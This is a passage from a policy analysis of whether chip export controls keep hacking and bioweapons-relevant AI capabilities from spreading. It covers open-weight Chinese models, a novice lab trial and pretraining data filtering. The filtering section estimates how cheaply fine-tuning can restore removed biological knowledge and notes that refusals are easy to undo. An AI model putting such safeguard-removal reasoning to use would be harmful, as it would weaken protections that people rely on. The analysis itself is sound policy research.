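The general lag is shorter partly because it covers subjects in which open models have almost caught up. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6 per cent of a set of difficult school mathematics problems, against 99.5 per cent for Mythos Preview. It was much further behind at building exploits. The general figures are also averages over many months, whereas the cyber figures each describe one or two models. According to Epoch AI, the average gap of four months equalled 8 points on its general index,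 similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain, but other companies passed some of the intermediate scores sooner.

Epoch AI has also compared the best American models with the best Chinese ones, whether or not their developers published the weights. It found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This comparison is more relevant to rivalry between the two countries than to someone who wants to download a model.

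Cyber skills at the level of February's closed models became public within roughly four to seven months. GLM-5.3 made a substantial part of Mythos Preview's exploit-building ability public within five months. Mythos Preview's ability to carry out long attacks may have stayed out of public reach longer.

### Did the chip controls fail?

Whether GLM-5.3 shows that chip controls don't work depends on how Z.ai trained it, and most of that information isn't public. Epoch AI lists no training compute for GLM-5 or the models that followed it, and there seems to be no reliable public account of which chips were used to train GLM-5.3.

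Estimates for earlier models give a rough idea of the computing involved. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, which GLM-4.7 easily outperforms. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, another large Chinese model, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴. It scored about as well as Grok 4, which is estimated to have taken 86 times as many operations, though that estimate is speculative.

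GLM-5.3 is probably larger than GLM-4.7, so 10²⁵ operations is a plausible guess for its original training. That would cost about $21 million at the prices assumed earlier. Z.ai could have afforded this, since it had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The training would have taken about a year on 750 H100s or three months on 3,000. If it required ten times as many operations, Z.ai would have needed about 32,000 H100s for three months. That is under 4 per cent of the number of advanced chips that US officials approved for Chinese companies in the first half of 2026.

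Z.ai faced tighter rules than most of those companies, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had added it to the Entity List in January 2025. The listing doesn't establish what hardware Z.ai trained on. It could have used chips it already owned, Chinese chips, rented computing or smuggled hardware, and some of these would have been legal.

GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion parameters, and the discrepancy is unresolved.) Z.ai improved the model through post-training, partly by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 was announced only 59 days after GLM-5.2, and its success rate on Anthropic's test of exploiting programs was 4 per cent, up from zero for GLM-5.2.

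Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much compute that practice took, but it could have been a large amount, because the model has to attempt each task many times. Even so, a developer that already has a capable general model can apparently add a lot of hacking skill in a couple of months. Controls that make the next big training run more expensive would do little to prevent this.

Z.ai may also have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry claimed Z.ai had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond. GPT-5.5 had been available for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out, which left little time to collect its answers and train on them, but probably enough for some post-training. If the claim is true, Z.ai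 benefited from compute that American companies had paid for, without needing to import chips for it.

The delay formula from earlier provides a rough check. If Mythos Preview took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimate for Grok 4, and the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a company with 10²⁵ operations should need 20 months to match it. A company with 10²⁶ should need eight months. Z.ai apparently matched one of Mythos Preview's abilities in less than five. Mythos Preview might have taken less compute than assumed, or GLM-5.3 more. Targeted practice and training on American models' answers could also have shortened the wait. And if GLM-5.3 is only as good as February's models, Z.ai reached an easier target than the formula assumes.

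The case therefore allows several conclusions about the controls:

- The controls may have limited Z.ai's compute as intended, and better methods made up for the shortage. In that case they did their job and still failed to keep the capability away from it. This would be the most direct evidence against denial through chips.
- The controls may have been leaky. If Z.ai trained on chips that the rules were supposed to keep from it, the case shows that enforcement failed, but says little about what a tighter limit could do.
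- Compute may not have been the constraint. If Z.ai needed only a modest cluster and the right post-training, a somewhat tighter limit would have changed little, even with perfect enforcement.

These conclusions can all be partly true. The short interval between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 suggests that compute was not the main constraint on the final step, since Z.ai kept the same base model. The evidence is much weaker for the base model, because its training compute and chips are unknown. Nobody seems to have shown that chip controls actually limited Z.ai's computing power, so the case can't be called a clear failure of those controls.

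Z.ai's hardware matters less for people who download GLM-5.3. At one byte for each of its 700 billion weights, the model takes up about 700 gigabytes, so it would need the same two rented servers as the other very large open models. A run of 12 to 48 hours would cost roughly $600 to $2,300, in line with the $1,000 Epoch AI spent per Firefox version. The imaginary group with $100,000 could pay for dozens of runs.

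A tighter limit on Z.ai alone might not have delayed those users for long either. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early benchmark results suggest it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If Z.ai had never finished GLM-5.3, people looking for a comparable open model might have waited only about ten more weeks. To delay them further, the controls would have had to hold back every Chinese developer willing to publish its weights, and they still would not have affected an American or European company willing to do so.

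## Can chip controls keep biological weapons assistance out of reach?

Chip controls probably can't keep AI help with biological weapons out of reach for long. Some of the relevant models took so little compute that a single chip could train them. Open-weight general models are probably already more capable than the models that first alarmed their developers. It is much less clear how useful this help is. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who could use AI were no more likely to finish the work than novices who had only the internet.

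### Models that work on DNA and proteins

General-purpose models such as GPT-5.5 answer questions in ordinary language, while specialised biological models work on protein or DNA sequences, for example by predicting a protein's shape, as AlphaFold does, or proposing a new genome. Pilz and colleagues point out that training AlphaFold took 10²⁰ operations, three orders of magnitude fewer than training GPT-3 in the same year, 2020. President Biden's executive order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models than for other models, but AlphaFold still fell below it by a factor of a thousand.

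Some newer models are much bigger than AlphaFold. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on DNA instead of text. Arc and Stanford University used them to design complete genomes for phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs became working phages that killed the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Arc has published the models' sizes and the amount of DNA they were trained on. Based on those figures and the usual six training operations per weight for each letter of DNA, Evo 1 took about 1.3 × 10²² operations to train and the largest Evo 2 about 2.2 × 10²⁴.

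| Model | Training operations | Time on one server of eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2020) | 10²⁰ | 9 hours |
| Evo 1 | 1.3 × 10²² | 7 weeks |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 years |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 years |

A hardware limit can therefore still restrict the training of some biological models. The small group from the earlier calculations could have trained Evo 1 on its one server, but not the largest Evo 2. The sanctioned company with 750 rented chips could have trained Evo 2 in under three months.

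In practice, neither would need to, because Arc published the weights of both models. Open release is common in this field. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool, as open-source software in December 2025. It combines abilities that used to require several specialised models and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological security.)

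A chip limit strict enough to stop this kind of work would have to cover single servers in university laboratories around the world, most of which do ordinary medical research. Export controls were never meant for that, and it's hard to see how anyone would enforce such a limit.

A design tool also produces only a sequence, which is far from a weapon. Somebody has to know what to ask for, judge whether the answer makes sense, and then build and test the result. In the phage experiment, experienced scientists did all this. Specialised models therefore seem most useful to experts, while the worry about general models is that they might make up for a lack of expertise.

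### What developers say about their general models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the very specialised expertise that even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

In its October 2026 model report, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities. It uses automated filters to block requests for that kind of help. It concluded that the model does not meet CB-2. Outside experts who tested the model found that it had few new ideas and sometimes misrepresented published research because it had relied on the abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject did not notice.

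The CB-1 finding is a precaution. In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged when discussing Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability as a precaution. That level resembles CB-1 because it covers meaningful help for novices trying to create known threats. Two months earlier, Anthropic had activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" significant help to people with a basic scientific background. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes both decisions.

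Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model), *Claude Fable 5*, called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on tests that need human experts. Such tests are slow and expensive, so outsiders will struggle to repeat them on every new open-weight model.

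Anthropic also treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model from October 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities. By Anthropic's cautious standard, this level of concern reached its small model 17 months after its flagship. It's unclear how much compute an outsider would need to train such a model, because Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's training compute and may have used its larger models to help train it. Anthropic also tested Haiku's biological abilities only with automated tests, on which it scored below Opus 5.

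Independent tests show that general models know a great deal of biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot complicated laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent in 2025, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. In June 2026, SecureBio reported that the leading models had passed its human-expert baselines and were still improving. An unreleased model it tested in August set a new record on the virology test.

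### How far behind are open models?

There seems to be no published estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. AISI's estimate covers only cyber capabilities. SecureBio's public dashboard has scores for models from nine companies, which could probably be used to estimate the lag in biology.

The most useful indirect evidence comes from CAISI, which found that GLM-5.2, published by Z.ai in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On a set of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent, against 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 83.0 for Mythos Preview. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. These scores make it unlikely that the best open models are years behind in biology, although the questions were not about making weapons. A lag of four to eight months seems a reasonable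 guess.

GPT-5.2 came out five months after ChatGPT agent and seven months after Claude Opus 4. If GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 in biology as well as overall, it is probably at least as capable as the models for which OpenAI and Anthropic first adopted these precautions. In that case, anyone could download a model that capable by June 2026 at the latest, about 13 months after Opus 4 appeared. Z.ai might have trained its model on less biology than American companies use, which would weaken this inference.

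Most actors would have to wait longer to train such a model from scratch. Anthropic hasn't published the compute used to train Opus 4, but we can assume it was 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimate for Grok 4. By the earlier formula, if the requirement falls tenfold a year, the sanctioned company could start training an equivalent model in early 2027 and the small group in late 2029. If the requirement falls only threefold a year, which is conceivable for biology, those dates become late 2028 and 2034.

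CAISI also measured how often models answer sensitive questions about biology. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models and gave more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test measures only whether a model answers and in how much detail, so a fluent but wrong answer would still count.

Open weights also make misuse harder to notice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A company can block users this way only when the model runs on its own service.

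### An experiment with 153 novices

Better test scores matter only if a user can turn the advice into results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could do this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

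The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks with harmless materials. Together the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but provided no instructions, and participants had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

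The main outcome was the number of people who completed the three central tasks. Four did in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce.

The AI group did better on some other measures. About 68.8 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. They then combined the results from all five tasks, using a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from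 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a lower chance of success, no effect and a substantial benefit.

For the three central tasks together, the estimated multiplier on the success rate was 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate by 1.3 gives about 9 per cent, and multiplying it by 2.35 gives about 16 per cent, so most novices would still fail even at the top of the range.

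The trial is good evidence against a dramatic benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out a moderate, useful one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Opus 4 was among the models available. Anthropic could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic scientific training, yet in this trial, help from it and competing models made little measurable difference to who finished. Anthropic's precaution may still have been sensible, because it had to decide before anyone had run such an experiment. But the trial is a reason not to treat a CB-1 label as proof that a novice with the model can make a weapon.

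### Would a better model have helped?

The trial used models that are more than a year old, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial with a 2026 model. How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the participants failed.

One possible reason is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by watching and doing. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people in the AI group also lost some confidence in the models, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. If practical skill was the obstacle, a model that gives better answers in writing might make little difference.

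Another possible reason is that the models gave bad advice. For DNA assembly, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a more accurate model would remove some of it, and the 2025 result would understate what newer models can do.

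Under the second explanation, the trial is less reassuring about later models. But that doesn't settle the matter, because the experts who tested Opus 5.5 in 2026 still found errors that an untrained user would miss. A novice can't easily recognise such an error until weeks of work have failed.

The participants could also have used the models better. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, although the models could analyse images. But those who used AI more had no more success growing cells. Hong and colleagues think effective use may take more skill than the participants gained from four hours of training. They warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because newer tools that specialise in biology make fewer mistakes.

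In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the participants practised separate tasks without having to combine them. But a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and divide the work. The trial also left out trained biologists, who can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. They might gain more from a good model than novices do, particularly for the new weapons that CB-2 covers.

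### Obstacles that don't shrink with compute

The catch-up rates given earlier don't apply to laboratory work. According to NTI, the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what it can carry out in a laboratory is a significant constraint. A model can explain why an experiment failed, but the user still has to repeat the experiment, and cheaper chips don't make cells grow faster.

This could change if machines take over more of the manual work. Hong and colleagues did not test AI models that control automated laboratory equipment, and such a system would reduce the need for manual skill. But if the attacker used someone else's equipment, its owner could check customers and refuse suspicious work.

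Materials are another obstacle. A group needs equipment and biological supplies, some of which only specialist companies sell, and buying them can attract attention. Companies that make DNA to order are an important safeguard because they can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying it. The rules for this screening were becoming stricter in 2026. In the spring, NTI reported on what it called the first serious bipartisan US bill to make it mandatory. By November, according to the journal *Science*, the US government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise.

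Screening has an advantage over chip controls because it works the same way whether the buyer got help from a frontier model, an old open one or a textbook. But it might miss a sequence from a design tool that works similarly to a dangerous one without closely resembling it. Screening companies would then need methods that predict what a sequence does, and would have to keep improving them as design tools improve.

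Data could also limit what biological models can do. Text is plentiful on the internet, but measurements of how living things behave have to come from experiments. NTI regards data as a critical bottleneck and expects gaps in the data to widen the difference between open and proprietary models. If only a few organisations hold the data that a dangerous model would need, they can restrict access, and a rival can't make up for the missing data by buying more chips.

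This obstacle isn't permanent either. Pilz and colleagues point out that better algorithms also reduce how much data a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Once somebody has released a dataset, controlling it is as hard as controlling published weights.

### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the published model never learns it. Refusals are easy to undo because the knowledge remains in the model, whereas someone misusing a filtered model would have to supply the missing knowledge.

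O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training documents for terms connected with biological threats and set aside any document with at least two of them. In one version, they removed all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In another, they used a small AI classifier to check some of the documents and restored the ones it rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much compute as training.

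The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, but about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them further on it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens of text, while other safeguards for open models generally fail within a few hundred steps.

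That is a big improvement, but it isn't much of a compute barrier. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 could do that in less than nine hours, for about $26 at the rental price assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The dataset and test they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create, even though the material is fairly harmless. A collection useful for making weapons might be much harder to assemble, because it would require rare expertise.

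A more basic weakness of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information that appears in its instructions or search results. Someone who already has the right documents could give them to the model and ask it to explain them. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with another defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, which helped against some attacks. None of their defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

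The results also might not hold for the leading open models. O'Brien and colleagues tested far weaker models and measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, but the study did not test this. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had published details of what they removed or how well it worked.

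Developers of specialised biological models can leave out genetic sequences instead of text. Arc excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. A user who gets those sequences elsewhere could try to train the model on them, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with text.

Filtering also works only if every developer of a capable open model does it, and the number of such developers will grow as training gets cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues' test models each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, which is already within the small group's budget of one server for 90 days. Such a group could train a model of the same size on unfiltered data, although it would give very poor advice by current standards.

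## Do chip controls slow a rival's best models even if older capabilities spread?

Chip controls probably slow China's best models, but nobody knows by how much. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, and by Epoch AI's count their best models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It is hard to say how much of this gap the controls caused, because American policy has changed so often and Chinese companies have had so many ways around it.

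### Why a lead in compute can last

Defenders of the controls don't claim that they stop old capabilities from spreading. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, relies on the performance effect, since American companies can apply any better method on hundreds of thousands of chips. A Chinese laboratory matching last year's best American model is weak evidence of whether the controls work, because it would happen even if the American lead were growing. Judging the controls requires estimating how good this year's Chinese models would have been if their developers could have bought any chips they wanted.

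A chip shortage delays each new model and slows the research behind it. Most ideas for better training methods fail, so developers train many trial models to find the good ones. Lin and Heim compare this to trying out mixtures in a chemical experiment. A developer with ten times the chips can train roughly ten times as many trial models.

Developers also need chips to serve their customers, which leaves fewer for research. Suppose an American developer has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 10,000, and each needs 5,000 to serve its users. The American company has 95,000 left for research and training, and the Chinese company has 5,000, so a tenfold gap in total chips becomes a nineteenfold gap in chips for research and training. The Chinese company could serve fewer people, but it would lose revenue and training data, because developers increasingly train new models on what existing ones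 produce. Reasoning models increase the number of chips needed to serve users because they do more computation per answer.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expects chip controls to matter more later than they do now. It argues that the number of chips one laboratory can put into a single training run matters more than the number in the whole country. It judged that China could probably already match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips at xAI's site in Memphis, by pooling domestic chips, smuggled chips and the weaker versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. But a leading model might take millions of chips by 2030, up from about 25,000 for GPT-4 in 2023, and CSIS thinks such a mix will not be enough at that scale.

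That forecast assumes that developers will keep finding ever larger training runs worthwhile. Scharre's calculation, in which a rival stuck with old chips falls further behind each year, similarly assumes that chips will keep improving. If either trend stalls, the rival's disadvantage stops growing.

Critics reply that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. Lin and Heim answer that if a lack of compute helped research, small start-ups would lead the field instead of companies that have spent over $500 million on chips. This is a good reason to think more compute helps overall, but Chinese developers may still have put extra effort into saving compute because they had to.

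### What DeepSeek-V3's price left out

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, for $5.6 million. It then offered a reasoning model, R1, at 4 per cent of the price of OpenAI's o1. American technology shares fell sharply, and some commentators concluded that the chip controls had backfired.

The $5.6 million covered only the chip time for training the final model, calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the chips by the hour. It excluded staff, earlier experiments and failed attempts. DeepSeek disclosed using 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each. The company also had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s that it acquired before the controls began. Lin and Heim suggest that DeepSeek's efficient methods may have come from that earlier access to compute.

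Even the narrow figure was close to the usual trend. If GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, which fits Scharre's estimate, the cost fell about sevenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, or threefold a year. That rate is within the range of published estimates, and on the slow side once cheaper hardware is included.

V3 is also weak evidence of what a well-designed control could do. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Lin and Heim say matched the performance of the banned H100. They say the Commerce Department recognised within a month that allowing the H800 was a mistake, but took almost another year to correct it. If DeepSeek had been limited to H20s, each with 6.7 times less computing power than an H100, it would have needed about 13,700 of them to train V3 in the same time. That would have made V3 considerably more expensive, but probably not impossible for a company that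 already ran 10,000 A100s.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not say that chips had stopped mattering. He described "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint.

### Adaptation, leaks and commodities

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls will largely fail even to slow Chinese AI. It cites reports of widespread chip smuggling through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and says developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, designs and data. In its view, DeepSeek and others are adapting to the chip shortage rather than being held back.

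But Chatham House also accepts that the controls appear to limit the computing power of Chinese companies. A developer that adapts to a chip shortage can still do worse than it would have with plenty of chips, because the same methods would have achieved more on a larger cluster. The evidence of adaptation therefore shows that the controls haven't stopped Chinese AI, which few of their defenders expected.

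Chatham House argues that much of what a country gains from AI comes from using models throughout the economy, and that a smaller or slightly older model is good enough for many jobs. A seven-month lead at the frontier might then be worth little commercially. But wide use also takes a lot of chips, so a shortage could slow it even if the models were free.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) went further and questioned whether there was much of a lead to protect. It argued that progress had plateaued and that the leading models had become commodities, which users could hardly tell apart except by price and convenience. On this view, controls would bring very little benefit while costing American chipmakers their sales in the world's largest market and leaving it to Chinese competitors.

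That argument looks weaker now than it did in February. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was well above the trend. Models may well be interchangeable for drafting emails but differ greatly in how well they break into networks. Brookings did say its conclusion depends on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all mental work, not being close. Jake Sullivan, whom it was answering, has also argued that the right level of control depends on whether progress accelerates or stalls.

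The worry about Chinese competitors doesn't depend on a plateau. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, compares chip controls with the strict export rules Congress imposed on communications satellites in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites with no American parts, and American companies lost business. The column says, without giving a source, that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

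If American chipmakers lose the Chinese market, they could have less money for research, and China could end up with a chip supply that no American rule can cut off. In early 2025, Lin and Heim considered Huawei uncompetitive. Its Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as the chip it replaced, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. The Chinese government also wants domestic chips regardless of American policy. When the United States began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip.

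### Will cheap models catch up with expensive ones?

A lead in compute would also lose its value if extra compute stopped improving models much. In the working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that this will happen (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026).

Their argument starts from training loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute rises, roughly according to this formula:

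L = E + a / F^γ

F is the compute used, adjusted upwards for better methods, and a and γ are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is excess loss, which more compute can reduce. If γ is about 0.15, a typical value, then ten times as much compute removes about 30 per cent of the excess. The next tenfold increase removes 30 per cent of what is left, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

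The researchers then compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader that starts with the same budget but increases it 3.6-fold every year. Both use the same kind of data. Better methods double each developer's effective compute about every eight months, and better chips double the computing power a dollar buys every two years. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows fourfold a year, while the leader's grows about 14-fold.

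The table applies these rates with γ at 0.15. It gives excess loss as a percentage of its starting value.

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek developer's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 81 | 67 | 14 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 66 | 45 | 21 |
| 6 | $2.2 million | 29 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | $366 million | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| 15 | $221 billion | 4 | 0 | 4 |

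The gap peaks at about 24 between the third and fourth years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. By year 15, the leader is spending $221 billion for a smaller advantage than $3,600 bought it after one year. Under the formula, the gap must eventually shrink because it can never exceed the meek developer's excess loss, which falls towards zero.

If this is right, a Chinese developer would converge with the leader much sooner than the developer with $1,000, because it starts with far more money. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute always has about 1.4 times the leader's excess loss, but that difference matters less as both losses fall.

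The argument holds in practice only if a small difference in loss means a small difference in what models can do, which is doubtful. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with no ceiling. A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute therefore stays the same distance behind, and it falls further behind if the leader's budget grows faster than its own. Both formulas can fit the same models, because one describes how well models predict text and the other describes how well they do on increasingly difficult tests.

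Convergence is most plausible on tests with a maximum score. On one such test, a broad set of multiple-choice questions called MMLU, the researchers found that a gap first opens and later closes, but they acknowledge that this might reflect the limits of the test rather than equal intelligence. Results from 2026 fit that explanation. Open models have almost caught up on school mathematics, where the best models score nearly 100 per cent, but not on long cyberattacks.

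The formula also assumes that all developers train on the same data. But developers now train models partly on text written by other models and on practice tasks that a computer can mark, so a company with more compute can create more training data. The researchers are unsure whether their formula applies in that case, because an AI system could then go beyond imitating people. They also make an exception for contests between opponents, where a slight advantage can decide the result, though they suggest returns might diminish even there as both sides approach perfect play.

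Finally, the argument assumes that the developer with less computing power benefits from new methods as quickly and as much as the leader. That is unlikely, because developers keep methods secret and because the biggest improvements in Gundlach's own experiments helped large training runs far more than small ones. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect models to converge on any fixed task where performance has an upper limit, but a weak reason to expect China's best models to match America's while developers keep finding harder tasks for them.

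### How large is the gap?

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. (One heading gives 4.8 million, but the individual figures add up to 4.6.) About 2.7 million of the Chinese chips were Nvidia chips modified for export, and 1.9 million were Huawei's. The gap in computing power is probably more than threefold because American companies have better chips, but the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

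If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a threefold gap in compute would put China about six months behind. If it falls threefold a year, China would be a year behind. Epoch AI observed a lag of seven months, which falls between these estimates. The match may be a coincidence, since no laboratory trains its models on all of its country's chips.

Individual training runs suggest a much larger gap in compute. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue tried to identify the chips Chinese developers had used by examining the weights they published. Before training, a program sets a model's weights to random numbers, which depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on how the chip divides the work among its cores. Traces of these numbers survive in the finished model. DePue searched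 about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for ones that would reproduce those traces.

The fingerprints of six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, an Nvidia chip generation that nobody may sell to China without a licence. No such licences have been reported. The matches were far too strong to be chance, and the method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But it identifies only the chips that created a model's starting numbers. The same chips probably also trained the models, though the fingerprints don't prove it.

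DePue estimates that each run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 using 2,000 to 3,000. If each chip can perform about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 35 per cent of that, the Kimi K3 run took 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 2 to 4 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A developer with that share of the compute should be 17 to 20 months behind, according to the delay formula at the tenfold rate.

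The measured gap is much smaller than that. Much as with GLM-5.3, the reason may be efficient methods, training on American models' outputs, or American models that took less compute than Grok 4. Benchmarks might also overstate the Chinese models' abilities. Whatever the mix of causes, a large disadvantage in compute has so far produced only a modest delay.

Chinese executives still say they feel the restrictions. After the United States moved in November 2026 to limit the renting of chips abroad, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Lau and Liang both have reasons to want the rules relaxed, but Lau's remark suggests that rented chips had been important to Chinese companies.

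### Two years of changing rules

The measured effect of the controls depends on which version is studied, because the rules changed several times in 2025. The Trump administration dropped the worldwide licensing scheme in May and later cleared the H20 for sale to China. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) described as roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best.

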